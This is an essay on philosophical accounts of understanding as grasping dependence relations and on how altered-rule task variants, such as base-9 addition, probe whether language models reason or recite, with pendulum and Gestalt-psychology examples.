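# Understanding as grasping dependence relations, and how altered tasks test it in language models

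## The question and the basic notions

Some philosophers hold that understanding a thing means grasping what it depends on, and so being able to say how it would change if something else changed. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have built tests around a similar idea. They take a task that a model does well, alter its conditions, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

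An addition problem shows how such a test works. In base 10, the ordinary decimal system, 27 + 62 = 89, but in base 9 the answer is 100. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so we carry at nine instead of ten. In the right column, 7 + 2 is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. We can check this by converting to decimal. In base 9, 27 means two nines plus seven, or 25 in decimal, and 62 means six nines plus two, or 56. Their sum is 81, or nine nines, which is written 100 in base 9.

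One rule covers both cases. In base *b*, you add the two digits of a column and any 1 carried into it. If the total is less than *b*, you write it down and carry nothing. If it is *b* or more, you subtract *b*, write what remains and carry 1. Neither column of 27 + 62 carries in base 10, but both do in base 9. The answer 89 therefore depends on the base, although people doing everyday arithmetic never need to mention it.

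Someone who has only memorised decimal sums will answer 89 in both cases, and so will someone who has learned "carry at ten" as a fixed drill, even though base 9 has no digit 9. Someone who knows why columns carry will answer 100 in base 9, barring a slip. If all the questions are in base 10, nobody can tell these people apart by their answers. The same difficulty arises for machines. According to MIT News, a model's success in base 10 can give a false impression of its competence in addition. When a system gives right answers in familiar conditions, does it grasp what the answers depend on, and can we find out by altering the conditions?

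### Language models and prompts

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. A training program gives the network the start of a passage, compares the network's probabilities with the piece that actually comes next, and adjusts the values to make that piece slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the network can plausibly continue most kinds of text. It writes an answer by repeatedly selecting a likely next piece and adding it to the text. Developers usually train the model further on instructions and good replies, so that it answers a question instead of, say, continuing with more questions. The basic training does not teach arithmetic separately. Much of a model's ability to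 add comes from sums that happen to appear in its training text, most of which are in base ten.

The prompt is the text that a user gives the model to respond to, and any unusual condition has to go into it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023; published version 2024) told the model to act as a mathematician, told it that all numbers were in base 11 with the digits 0 to 9 and A, and asked for 59 + 37. The right answer is 95, while adding in base 10 gives 96. A prompt without solved examples, like this one, is called "zero-shot", and one with a few solved examples is called "few-shot". Neither kind of prompt changes the values set in training, so the model has to apply what it already has to a condition given in a single sentence.

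### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A model can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. Wu and colleagues elicited these steps by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and in some experiments they also supplied solved examples. One example adds 25 and 68 in base 11. The ones digits, 5 and 8, make thirteen, which is written as 12 in base 11, so the example puts down 2 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is 9, and the answer is 92. Writing steps helps because the model's output becomes part of the text it continues. The model can then use a written carry when it adds the next column, while a model that answers at once has to produce the whole result without written steps to draw on.

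A reasoning model writes long chains of thought without being asked to. Developers usually train one by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to good scores more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these systems brought particular improvement in mathematics, coding and science. The four models that Wu and colleagues tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all 2023 versions) predate reasoning models, so their failures do not by themselves show how current systems perform.

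### Recitation

A model may retrieve material that appears often in its training data instead of working it out. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, attributes word-for-word reproduction of training text largely to heavy duplication of particular examples. Earlier work reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the amount of memorised text that researchers can extract increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. Small sums are good candidates for memorisation because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and many of the resulting sums appear repeatedly on the web.

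Recitation means using an answer or procedure that was stored during training and works only under the usual conditions. A model that has stored "27 + 62 = 89" as a string is reciting, and so is a model that adds column by column but always carries at ten, whatever the base. The second model's limitation is harder to notice because it can add base-ten numbers that never appeared in its training text.

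A right answer to a common question does not show that the model recited it, either, since a correct 89 could come from recall or calculation. Even reproducing a long passage does not prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test in which models reproduce training passages with great success, but reproduce comparable passages from outside the training data at essentially the same rate, because they are copying text already in the prompt. Without that comparison, an observer would have mistaken the copying for memorisation.

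Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, so a model can do some of both. To add numbers, for example, it might have stored answers for the most common sums, a procedure specific to base 10 for the rest, and a less reliable general method that it can sometimes apply to other bases.

### Default tasks, variants and drops

A default task, such as addition in base 10, is a task under its usual conditions. Wu and colleagues take these to be the conditions that hold for most instances of the task in the text that models train on. People usually leave these conditions unstated, as when someone asks for 27 + 62 without specifying base 10.

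A counterfactual task variant, or variant for short, is the same task under stated unusual conditions. Addition in base 9 is a variant of addition in base 10. The general method is still to add column by column from the right, carrying where needed, but the answers can change. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Researchers can alter many other tasks similarly, such as by numbering list items from 1 in a programming language that numbers them from 0, or by swapping the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game.

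The altered tasks are "unusual" only relative to the default ones. Wu and colleagues define the altered conditions as "variations on the default conditions for a task". They point out that base-9 addition is not a novel concept, and they do not claim that their variants are absent from the training data. Some variants are fairly common, such as bases 8 and 16, which programmers use regularly. A variant is thus less familiar than its default task, but outsiders usually cannot measure how much less because developers seldom publish their training data.

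The drop is the accuracy on the default task minus the accuracy on the variant, in percentage points. If a model gets 95 of 100 sums right in decimal and 60 of 100 in base 9, its drop is 35 points. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both versions, while a model whose method works only under the default conditions should do worse on the variant. This inference holds only if the two versions are about equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee even for sums.

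The size of a drop also means little without the two scores it is calculated from. A model that gets only 10 of 100 decimal sums right cannot drop by more than 10 points, so its small drop would not show that it uses a general method. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sequence of chess moves is legal, guessing scores about 50 percent when the two answers are equally frequent, so a model that falls from 90 to 50 percent is doing no better than chance.

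### Two uses of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has an older use, for statements and questions about what would have been the case if something had been different. An example is the conditional "If cats were vegetarians, they would love cabbages." Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, used such conditionals to test five language models. Counterfactual questions often concern a particular past event, and answering them can require piecing together what happened from evidence.

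*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about an office lunch. Catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14 percent discount, and the caterer then adds a service fee per tray, the amount of which is not given. Six trays came to $353.88. What would eleven have cost, with all else unchanged? Six trays at $68 are $408, or $350.88 after the discount, so the fees account for the remaining $3.00, which is 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays are $748, or $643.28 after the discount, and $5.50 in fees brings the total to $648.78.

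The solution follows the three steps that the computer scientist Judea Pearl sets out for counterfactual reasoning. The solver first infers a hidden fact, here the fee, from what actually happened (abduction), then changes one thing and leaves the rest alone (intervention), and finally works out the result (prediction). If the problem had stated the fee, the solver could have skipped the inference and done an ordinary calculation with the new number of trays.

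The newer use comes from the 2023 study by Wu and colleagues, in which a "counterfactual" task is one that researchers pose under unusual rules. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, still describe the term as recently introduced and credit it to that study. Base-9 addition is counterfactual only in this newer sense, because 27 + 62 really is 100 in base 9 and there is no past event to reconstruct. Vashishtha and colleagues use the same sum to point out that changing the base sets one condition to a new value, and that the solver has no hidden state to infer.

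The two uses can lead to different answers. When we ask what people would write for the sum of twenty-seven and sixty-two if they had always counted in nines, we keep the quantities fixed. Twenty-seven is 30 in base 9, sixty-two is 68, and their sum, eighty-nine, is 108. The variant task keeps the numerals "27" and "62" but treats them as base-9 numbers, so its answer is 100. A prompt that says only "suppose we used base 9" could mean either, so marking 108 wrong might penalise a sensible interpretation. Wu and colleagues avoid this by stating in their prompts that all the numbers are already in the given base.

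Wu and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, calling "counterfactuals" an informal term in their field and contrasting their altered worlds with work on altered events in an otherwise ordinary world. Later descriptions have often omitted this contrast. heise online's *AI models learn by heart and do not reason* described the study as a test of assumptions about what would have happened if certain events had or had not occurred, then gave addition in other number systems as an example. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) discusses the sentence about vegetarian cats and the tasks with altered rules together, as counterfactual reasoning.

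Some questions do not fit clearly into either of the two categories. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) asks whether 6 is divisible by 2, supposing that 6 is a prime number, and analyses the question with the tools of causal inference. Like a variant, the question stipulates a changed premise. But a base-9 sum has a definite answer because the stated condition fixes every rule the solver needs, while the supposition about 6 does not specify which other facts about the number still hold. The answer is yes if the solver keeps 6 = 2 × 3, and no if the solver keeps the definition of a prime.

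Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work they criticise was not meant to study counterfactuals in the causal sense. They rightly object that using the label loosely misleads readers about what a result covers. For example, a model may be able to recover an unstated fee from a caterer's bill but still fail at base-9 addition because it carries at ten instead of nine.

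## Accounts of understanding as grasping dependence relations

Someone who knows why we carry digits in addition can add in a base they have never used, while someone who has only learned to "carry at ten" cannot. Several philosophers think this kind of difference separates understanding something from merely having correct information about it. They disagree about what a person who understands grasps, and about what kind of grasp it is. A pendulum makes these disagreements easier to follow because it gives exact numbers.

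A simple pendulum is a small weight, the bob, hanging from a light string. Its period, *T*, is the time it takes to swing across and back again. For small swings,

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

where *L* is the distance from the pivot to the centre of the bob and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth. A pendulum 1 m long has a period of about 2.0 seconds. At 4 m the period is about 4.0 seconds, because four times the length gives twice the square root. On the Moon, where *g* is 1.62, the 1 m pendulum takes about 4.9 seconds. The formula doesn't contain the mass of the bob, so a bob twice as heavy makes no difference, provided its centre hangs at the same distance from the pivot.

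A student who has worked through this formula and someone who has memorised a table of periods for pendulums between 10 cm and 5 m long will both say 2.0 seconds for 1 m and 4.0 seconds for 4 m. But if we ask about the Moon, the second person has no entry to consult. They also can't tell whether a heavier bob would change the period, because the table has no column for mass. That could mean either that mass makes no difference or that whoever compiled the table used the same bob throughout.

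### Changing one thing at a time

Many later writers take their account of what-if questions from *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward's book on causal explanation. For Woodward, a good explanation of an outcome shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors cited in the explanation had been different. He calls questions about such differences "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, or w-questions.

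Some ways of varying a factor don't reveal what depends on it. In a clockmaker's shop where the large clocks have long, heavy pendulums and the small clocks have short, light ones, the records will show that heavier bobs go with longer periods. An apprentice could use these records to predict a clock's period from the weight of its bob and would usually be right, but swapping the bob for a heavier one would not change the period.

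Woodward's notion of an intervention rules out the apprentice's mistake. An intervention on the bob's mass, with respect to the period, must meet four conditions. It must change the mass. While it operates, it alone must fix the mass, overriding whatever normally does so (here, the clockmaker's habit of matching bobs to cases). Any effect it has on the period must come through the mass. And it must not be correlated with any other cause of the period, such as the rod's length. Putting a new bob on the same rod meets these conditions, but walking over to a bigger clock doesn't, because the length changes too. Roughly, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The definition doesn't mention human beings, so it also covers changes nobody could carry out, such as weakening the Moon's gravity.

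Interventions also show which way a dependence runs, which the formula alone does not. We can rearrange the formula as *L* = *gT*²/4π² and calculate from a period of 2.0 seconds that the string is 1 m long. But if we push the bob by hand so that each swing takes 3 seconds, the string doesn't get longer. The period depends on the length, but not the reverse, although the algebra works both ways.

A relation is invariant, in Woodward's sense, if it still holds under at least some interventions on its variables. Invariance has limits and comes in degrees. The pendulum formula holds under large changes in length and gravity, but it fails for wide swings. A 1 m pendulum released from the horizontal has a period of about 2.4 seconds, 18 percent more than the formula gives. The link between mass and period in the clockmaker's records is much less invariant, since it fails as soon as somebody changes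 a bob.

### What the person has hold of

Woodward's theory is mainly about what makes something an explanation. To get an account of understanding from it, we also have to say what it takes for a person to grasp the relation that an explanation describes. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, proposes that grasping a relation is being able to answer what-if questions about it. He borrows an image from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a person who grasps the connection between two variables can anticipate that "wiggling" one will wiggle the other.

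In a later paper, *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014), Grimm defends an idea that goes back at least to Aristotle, that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. Most philosophers have taken this to mean knowing that a statement of the form "*p* because of *q*" is true. Grimm thinks that the statement is secondary and that a person primarily grasps a modal relation, one that concerns what could or would be the case as well as what is. On his definition, to know a cause in the sense that matters for understanding is to grasp how changes in one term of the causal relation would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in the other.

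Grimm supports this with an analogy from arithmetic. If your calculator shows that 207 + 86 = 293, you know a truth that could not have been otherwise, but you may not see that it couldn't. It doesn't help if a mathematician you trust adds that the sum is *necessarily* 293, because you can take that on trust too. You still lack insight into the numbers themselves. Similarly, the person with the memorised table can accept that the period is 2.0 seconds because the string is 1 m long, and still not know what the period would be with a string of a different length.

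The word "cause" is too narrow for all the dependence relations Grimm wants to include. Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on the death of her husband, Socrates, but his death did not bring it about by pushing or pulling. The properties of a whole also depend on those of its parts, and the beauty of a painting may depend on its colours. Following the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, Grimm counts causation as one kind of dependence among several. He regards the choice between "knowledge of causes", broadly understood, and "knowledge of dependencies" as a matter of terminology.

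Grimm starts from understanding *why* something is so. People also speak of understanding a thing, such as an economy, a machine or the motion of pendulums, which philosophers call objectual understanding. Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation* (2018), defines this in terms of a dependency model, which represents a network of dependence relations. A person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model of it. If the phenomenon has many parts, the model need only be good enough for the parts that matter in the context. The person's degree of understanding is proportional to the model's accuracy and comprehensiveness.

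Dellsén defines a model as any structure of information together with a key that links its parts to parts of the world. Equations become part of a model only when someone specifies what their letters stand for. A dependency model represents which things depend on which, causally or otherwise, and which do not. A dependency model of the pendulum could have an arrow from length to period, another from gravity to period, and an explicit note that no arrow runs from mass to period.

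Such a model can fall short by getting something wrong, which makes it less accurate, or by leaving something out, which makes it less comprehensive. Someone who has never considered gravity and thinks that only length matters has an incomplete model, and would wrongly expect a pendulum to have the same period on the Moon. The clockmaker's apprentice has the arrows from length and gravity but adds a third from mass, so his model is inaccurate. Improving a model in one respect may make it worse in the other. For example, adding air resistance with a crude rule for drag makes the model more comprehensive but less accurate. Dellsén thinks that such a change can still increase understanding overall if the gain is large enough.

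Dellsén explains the ordinary yes-or-no use of "understands" by a threshold that varies with context. A clockmaker may count as understanding pendulums in a conversation about repairs, but not in an examination on mechanics. Context also determines which factors are worth including. For example, noting that the price of bread doesn't affect a pendulum doesn't improve anyone's understanding of pendulums. Dellsén doesn't give a rule for combining accuracy and comprehensiveness, so his definition only partly ranks the earlier examples. The student with the correct formula understands more than the apprentice or the person who has forgotten about gravity, but the definition doesn't rank those two against each other.

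Dellsén measures a model against the dependence relations that actually hold. Le Bihan, in *Enlightening falsehoods* (2017), considers a wider range of possibilities. On her definition, to have some "modal understanding" of phenomena is to know one's way around at least part of their "possibility space". This space consists of the dependency structures that produce the phenomena in every possible world where all or some of them occur, along with the relations between these structures. A dependency structure is a set of factors and the relations between them.

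Le Bihan distinguishes three levels at which someone can navigate such a space. At the first, a person knows how one structure gives rise to the phenomena. Suppose a small weight moves back and forth along an arc every 2.0 seconds. A 1 m string can produce this motion, as can a round bowl with a radius of 1 m in which the weight slides without friction. At the second level, the person also knows how the structures are related. The wall of the bowl pushes the weight towards the centre just as the string pulls it, and the same formula applies to both.

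The third level concerns constraints on every structure in the space. We can find one for the pendulum by looking at units. Suppose the period depends only on length, gravity, mass and the angle of the swing. Length comes in metres and gravity in metres per second squared, so *L*/*g* comes in seconds squared and its square root in seconds. Mass comes in kilograms, which nothing else on the list can cancel. Any structure built from these factors alone must therefore give a period of √(*L*/*g*) multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the angle. For small swings this quantity is close to 2π. Le Bihan's own example of a third-level constraint is Bell's theorem in quantum physics. She reads it as showing that no theory can recover all the quantum phenomena if it gives every experiment a single outcome and also rules out influences between distant places.

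The accounts differ most clearly over someone who has mastered a false theory. Le Bihan considers the ideal gas, whose molecules, unlike those of any real gas, are point-like and do not attract one another. On Le Bihan's account, a person who knows how an ideal gas would produce some of the behaviour of real gases has some modal understanding of gases. They have more if they also know how the behaviour changes once the molecules have size and attract each other. For Dellsén, the same person's understanding depends on how close the model comes to the relations in actual gases. Grimm's account also requires actual relations, since a person cannot grasp a connection that doesn't exist.

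### Knowledge or ability: the house fire

So far "grasping" has only been a label for whatever connects a person to a dependence relation. Dellsén deliberately leaves it that way. Others have tried to say what it is, and their main test case comes from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down while the family is out. The young son asks why, and a reliable adult (the fire chief, in Grimm's version) tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard thinks the boy now *knows* that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, but doesn't understand why it burned down, because he has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire".

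If that is right, knowing the cause is not enough for understanding. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa requires less. According to the definition Dellsén quotes from him, a person minimally understands why something is so if they believe that some factor explains it, and that belief is approximately true. On Khalifa's view, the boy already has this minimal understanding and could understand more by grasping more of the explanation.

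Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), ties understanding to a set of abilities that she calls "cognitive control". Someone who understands why *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the conclusion *p* from *q*. If we replace the reason with a slightly different one, they can also work out the new conclusion. In her example, as Grimm reports it, eating meat is wrong because of the suffering of farmed animals, and someone believes this on the word of a reliable authority. This person may have nothing to say when asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions. Hills concludes that they know why eating meat is wrong without understanding why.

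The boy would do badly on questions of this kind about the fire, such as whether a damaged lamp cord could have started it or whether the house would have been safe with the electricity switched off. He has no idea how wiring leads to fire, so he could only guess. Similarly, the table-memoriser can give the period for any length in the table, but cannot work out the new period if gravity changes.

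Grimm replies that the boy could take in the fire chief's statement in two ways. He might merely accept it and be ready to repeat it to his friends. Or he might see that, other things being equal, the house would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. In the second case, Grimm says, the boy has some understanding, while the fire chief, who can also say what it was about the wiring that started the fire, has much more. Grimm compares this with chopping onions. He thinks he understands why his eyes are watering, although a chemist could name the sulphur compounds responsible and predict which other vegetables would have the same effect. If understanding always required that deeper explanation, it would be hard to say why the chemist could stop at chemistry without going on to physics, and we would understand very little.

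He adds that the first way of taking in the statement may not be possible. A child who doesn't see that "because" implies some such difference might only be parroting the words, or believing that whatever the fire chief said is true. Then the child would not know the cause either, and Pritchard's example would no longer be a case of knowledge without understanding.

Grimm's warning about a regress is fair, but his minimum is very low. The boy can get from "because of faulty wiring" to "not with sound wiring" using only the meaning of the word "because". He could do the same if the chief had blamed a faulty "ballast", even without knowing what a ballast was. Similarly, someone who hears that a pendulum's period depends on its length can say that a different length would give a different period, but not whether a longer string would make the pendulum slower or faster, or by how much. Hills's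 test is more demanding because it covers a range of neighbouring cases, and it avoids the regress because it does not require an ever deeper mechanism. It leaves open how many of those cases a person has to get right, but Dellsén's movable threshold seems a reasonable answer.

In his earlier paper, Grimm gives a reason to doubt that the boy could close the gap by collecting more facts. A teacher might tell you that a certain proof explains a theorem, then that the key is that one number is divisible by another, and so on through every step. You could accept each claim on trust and still not see how the theorem depends on any of them. Grimm concludes that accepting claims in this way, however many, never amounts to grasping. He still allows that understanding could be a kind of knowledge, and suggests that some beliefs are "thicker" than others and include the ability to see how things would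 vary. By 2014 he says outright that grasping is a kind of ability. His position is then much closer to Hills's than the labels "knowledge account" and "ability account" suggest. They differ mainly over how much ability a person needs to count as understanding.

### Does it matter how the person got there?

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, it should be subject to the same restrictions as knowledge, including the one on luck. Since Edmund Gettier's work, most philosophers have accepted that a true, well-supported belief isn't knowledge if it is true only by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that this restriction doesn't apply to understanding. Suppose you learn from a history book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. The book is accurate, but nearly every other book within reach is full of errors, and you could easily have picked one of those. Kvanvig thinks you don't know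 what the book has taught you, but you do understand it, because you can see how the facts fit together and answer questions about them correctly.

Grimm rejected this in 2006 with a counterexample. A blacksmith likes to put chestnuts on a very hot anvil and tap each one at the exact moment when the heat makes it burst. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself shatters the chestnut. A visitor, Becky, sees this and concludes that the blow broke it. She is right, but on any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks this is why we hesitate to say she understands. He also argues that the missing details of the Comanche case can be filled in differently, and that whenever we are inclined to deny knowledge, we are inclined to deny understanding too.

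Eight years later Grimm was less sure. He allowed that when we judge whether people understand, we may care mainly about whether they have the relevant ability and much less about how they got it. He tentatively suggested that knowledge of causes, in his sense, might be compatible with luck. The dispute affects what we can learn from a person's answers to what-if questions. The lucky reader and someone who grew up among reliable history books would give the same answers about the Comanches. If Kvanvig is right, this doesn't matter, because both understand. But if Grimm was right in 2006, even the best answers can't establish whether someone understands without some information about that person's past.

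### Understanding without an explanation

Dellsén argues that understanding a phenomenon does not require being able to explain it. His examples also give reason to doubt that understanding always consists in finding out what something depends on.

He takes one of them from Galileo, by way of the philosopher Peter Lipton. If heavy objects fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one would slow it down, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone alone, so it would also fall faster. It can't do both, so heavy objects don't fall faster than light ones. (Gravity pulls harder on a heavier object, but that object also needs a proportionally larger force to accelerate it, which is also why the mass of a pendulum's bob doesn't affect its period.) The argument doesn't explain the acceleration of falling objects, because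 it doesn't show what that acceleration *does* depend on, but it does seem to improve our understanding of falling.

Lipton thought that it improved our understanding by showing that something was necessary. Dellsén disagrees, and compares it with a case in which nothing is necessary. The Sun and the Moon look almost the same size in the sky because the Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and happens to be about 400 times as far away. There is no connection between their apparent sizes, though we might well suspect one. Learning this also improves our understanding, although things could easily have been otherwise. In both cases we discover an *independence*, and a dependency model becomes more comprehensive when it includes one.

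Khalifa's reply to Lipton also applies here. He says that Galileo's argument gives us only "proto-understanding", because it rules out some possible explanations without supplying a correct one. Dellsén objects that this leaves us with no understanding of falling at all, which few people find plausible. He also points out that proto-understanding, as Khalifa describes it, comes from comparing rival explanations, but someone can follow Lipton's version of the argument without having any rivals in mind.

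Some facts may have no explanation. Kvanvig imagines a system in which an electron has an equal chance of going left or right and nothing determines which it does. We can understand this system, but not by explaining why the electron went left. Khalifa counters that we can explain it by citing the process the electron went through, as long as a different process would have given a different probability. Dellsén changes the example so that the electron goes through one of two processes, each of which gives it a one-half chance of going left. Learning which process it went through doesn't change that probability, so by Khalifa's standard this doesn't explain the electron's direction. Dellsén thinks it still helps us understand what happened.

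Another of Dellsén's cases is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons occupy fixed orbits. The model used these orbits to explain why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, but it did not explain the orbits themselves, which Bohr assumed. Yet scientists commonly describe it as an advance in understanding *the atom*, not only the light. Dellsén can agree with them, because his network includes what depends on the atom as well as what the atom depends on.

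Dellsén admits that his opponents could deny that there is any understanding in these cases, though that seems hard to accept in the case of Galileo. But the examples also change the claim they are supposed to support, because if we can understand something better by learning that it depends on nothing, or that it doesn't depend on mass, then not every gain in understanding requires grasping what a thing depends on. This leaves a slightly weaker requirement, that one should know what would *and would not* make a difference. What-if questions cover both, because "nothing would change" can be a correct answer.

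### Dependence where nothing can be changed

Mathematics raises a different problem. A theorem depends in some sense on the axioms and on the facts cited in its proof, and a person can understand why it is true. But we can't intervene on a number the way we can shorten a string while leaving everything else alone. For example, we can't make 7 divisible by 2 and keep the rest of arithmetic the same. So if what-if questions are always about interventions, there are none to ask about mathematics.

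One response is to link the two less closely. Woodward allows that a derivation may answer a what-if question that doesn't correspond to any intervention, and he suggests treating such cases as non-causal explanations. Grimm and Dellsén include non-causal relations among the dependence relations that a person can grasp, and Le Bihan allows for logical ones. This keeps mathematics within the theory, but it removes a useful feature of Woodward's account, since the notion of an intervention specifies quite precisely what is to vary and what is to stay fixed.

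In practice, something can often sensibly vary. The argument from units shows why a pendulum's mass cannot affect its period, and no one can intervene on the fact that kilograms don't cancel against metres and seconds. But we can ask what would happen if another factor were involved. If the weight instead bounces up and down on a spring, the spring's stiffness matters too. Stiffness is measured in kilograms per second squared, so the kilograms can now cancel, and the period does depend on the mass. Someone who understands the argument can predict this. Similarly, a person who understands a proof about one number can usually say for which other numbers it would work. These questions replace one case with another without changing the laws of arithmetic. They don't help with a question such as what would follow if 7 were even, and it is unclear whether someone who understands arithmetic should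 be able to answer that.

### Models that are false

Understanding seems to require getting things right. Grimm gives the example of a refrigerator that has stopped working. You find it unplugged and think you understand why it stopped. But a short circuit had stopped it, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. However clear the connection seemed to you, you did not understand why the refrigerator had stopped.

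Yet science uses many models that are known to be false. The pendulum formula, for example, strictly requires a weightless string, a vacuum and infinitely small angles, and no real pendulum meets any of these conditions. Ross reports that the philosopher Catherine Elgin takes the success of such idealisations as evidence that understanding doesn't have to be factive, meaning that it doesn't strictly require truth. If she is right, a person can understand pendulums partly through falsehoods.

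Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, accepts that our best models are inaccurate throughout but still holds that understanding has to be true. He argues that by using the models we grasp a set of true modal information. The pendulum illustrates how this can work. When a 1 m pendulum swings 30 degrees to each side, its real period is nearly 2 percent longer than the formula gives. The percentage error depends only on the angle, so it is the same for a 4 m pendulum swinging through the same angle. The formula is therefore slightly wrong about both periods but correctly implies that four times the length gives twice the period. In a separate paper on Elgin's work, Le Bihan similarly argues that false assumptions are useful because they give us access to partial truths contained in the models.

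This reply works well for idealisations like the weightless string, but it does not show that every false model has a core of true what-if answers. Someone has to check in each case which answers are true. The person in front of the refrigerator is wrong about the change that matters, because plugging it back in would not have started it again. The difference between the two examples seems to be that the person who uses the pendulum formula, despite believing something false about strings, is right about what would happen if the length changed.

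### Is it enough to know which things depend on which?

The most recent criticism of Dellsén concerns how much detail a dependency model contains. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept his central idea but argue that it doesn't distinguish a scientist's understanding from a layperson's. Their example is a standard model of predators and prey, the Lotka–Volterra equations:

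d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*

Here *x* is the number of prey, say hares, and *y* the number of predators, say lynxes. The constants stand for the natural growth of the prey (α), the rate at which predators kill them (β), the growth in predators from eating prey (δ) and the natural death rate of the predators (γ). A diagram with arrows from each factor to the population it affects would include every factor and no false arrows, so it seems fully comprehensive and accurate. But it would not show that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, with the predators following the prey, which is much of what an ecologist understands about them.

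The same is true of the pendulum. A diagram with arrows to the period from length and gravity, and none from mass, is correct. A person who grasped only this would know that a 4 m pendulum has a different period from a 1 m one, but could not say that it is twice as long. Linnemann and Michels propose that the variables in a dependency model should be able to take many values and that the model should specify how they vary together, as in Woodward's theory. They add another measure of a model's quality, "scientific model embeddedness", its closeness to the models that scientists use for the subject.

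The first part of this repair is convincing, but the second is more doubtful because it makes a person's understanding depend on what other people have already worked out. Someone who discovered the pendulum law before any scientist had written it down would have had no reference model to be close to, but would surely have understood pendulums better than their contemporaries. It may be simpler to say that a diagram without quantities leaves out something about the dependence itself. Linnemann and Michels mention a similar option, widening the notion of accuracy, but prefer a separate measure because it works better for subjects with several competing models. Dellsén includes the interpreted Lotka–Volterra equations among his examples of models, so he has no obvious reason to insist on arrows without quantities.

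Their other objection is that scientists know the limits of their models, and that this knowledge is part of their understanding. A physicist who models a basketball as a point without spin knows that the model is good enough for estimating the angle of a shot but useless for advice about spin. Linnemann and Michels want dependency models to include this information alongside the network of dependencies. Where a scientific model doesn't apply, a dependency model based on it should not count as good enough for genuine understanding, however well it does elsewhere.

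Dellsén could answer part of this with his existing account. The pendulum formula fails for wide swings because the period depends on the angle. Someone who knows this has a more comprehensive model of pendulums and doesn't need separate information about the formula. The spin of the basketball looks like a missing arrow of the same kind. Another example is harder for his account to handle. Suppose biologists estimate the fish population of a lake from what they catch in a net. Fish small enough to slip through the mesh won't be counted, and a competent biologist takes this into account. But the number of small fish in the lake doesn't depend on the size of the mesh, so no arrow between things in the lake could represent what the biologist knows.

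## From the philosophical account to a test

The accounts of understanding differ, but they all imply that a person who understands something should be able to cope when it changes. To turn this into a test, we have to decide what to change and what a wrong answer would show, which psychologists had to do long before there were language models.

### Parallelograms, darts and fish

Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, described lessons on the area of a parallelogram in *Productive Thinking* (1945). His son, Michael Wertheimer (1996), discusses the book in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, which contrasts "reproductive" thinking, based on memory, with "productive" thinking, based on seeing how the parts of a problem fit together.

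Suppose a parallelogram leans slightly to the right and has a base of 10 cm and a height of 4 cm. You can cut a right-angled triangle off its left end and move it to the right end to make a rectangle, so the area is 10 × 4, or 40 square centimetres. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) retells lessons in which one group of students learned to see this rearrangement, while another learned to draw a perpendicular and apply a memorised formula. Both groups did well on typical parallelograms, but only the students who had seen the rearrangement could find the areas of unfamiliar figures, while the others said, "We haven't had that yet."

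The drill can fail on a narrow parallelogram that leans a long way. If the base is 3 cm, the height is 4 cm and the top sits 5 cm further to the right than the base, a line straight down from the upper left corner misses the base by 2 cm, so there is no triangle to cut off. Someone who knows what the cut is for can turn the paper until the figure rests on its long side, and then the cut works. TECFA's *Gestalt Theory (Wertheimer)*, a teaching summary, likewise describes how the standard procedure fails when the shape or orientation is new, and children then have to work from the structure of the figure.

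The National Research Council gives no scores for these lessons. A student who replies "We haven't had that yet" may be unable to solve the problem, or may just think the teacher shouldn't be asking it.

The National Research Council also describes an experiment from 1908 in which two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Water bends light, so the target isn't where it appears to be. Only one group had this explained to them. The groups did equally well at 12 inches, but when the target was moved to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better. Seen from almost directly above, a target at 12 inches looks about 9 inches deep and one at 4 inches looks about 3, so the error shrinks from 3 inches to 1. A child who has only got used to the larger error will overcorrect in shallow water. Changing the depth comes close to an intervention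 in Woodward's sense, because light still bends as before and nothing else changes.

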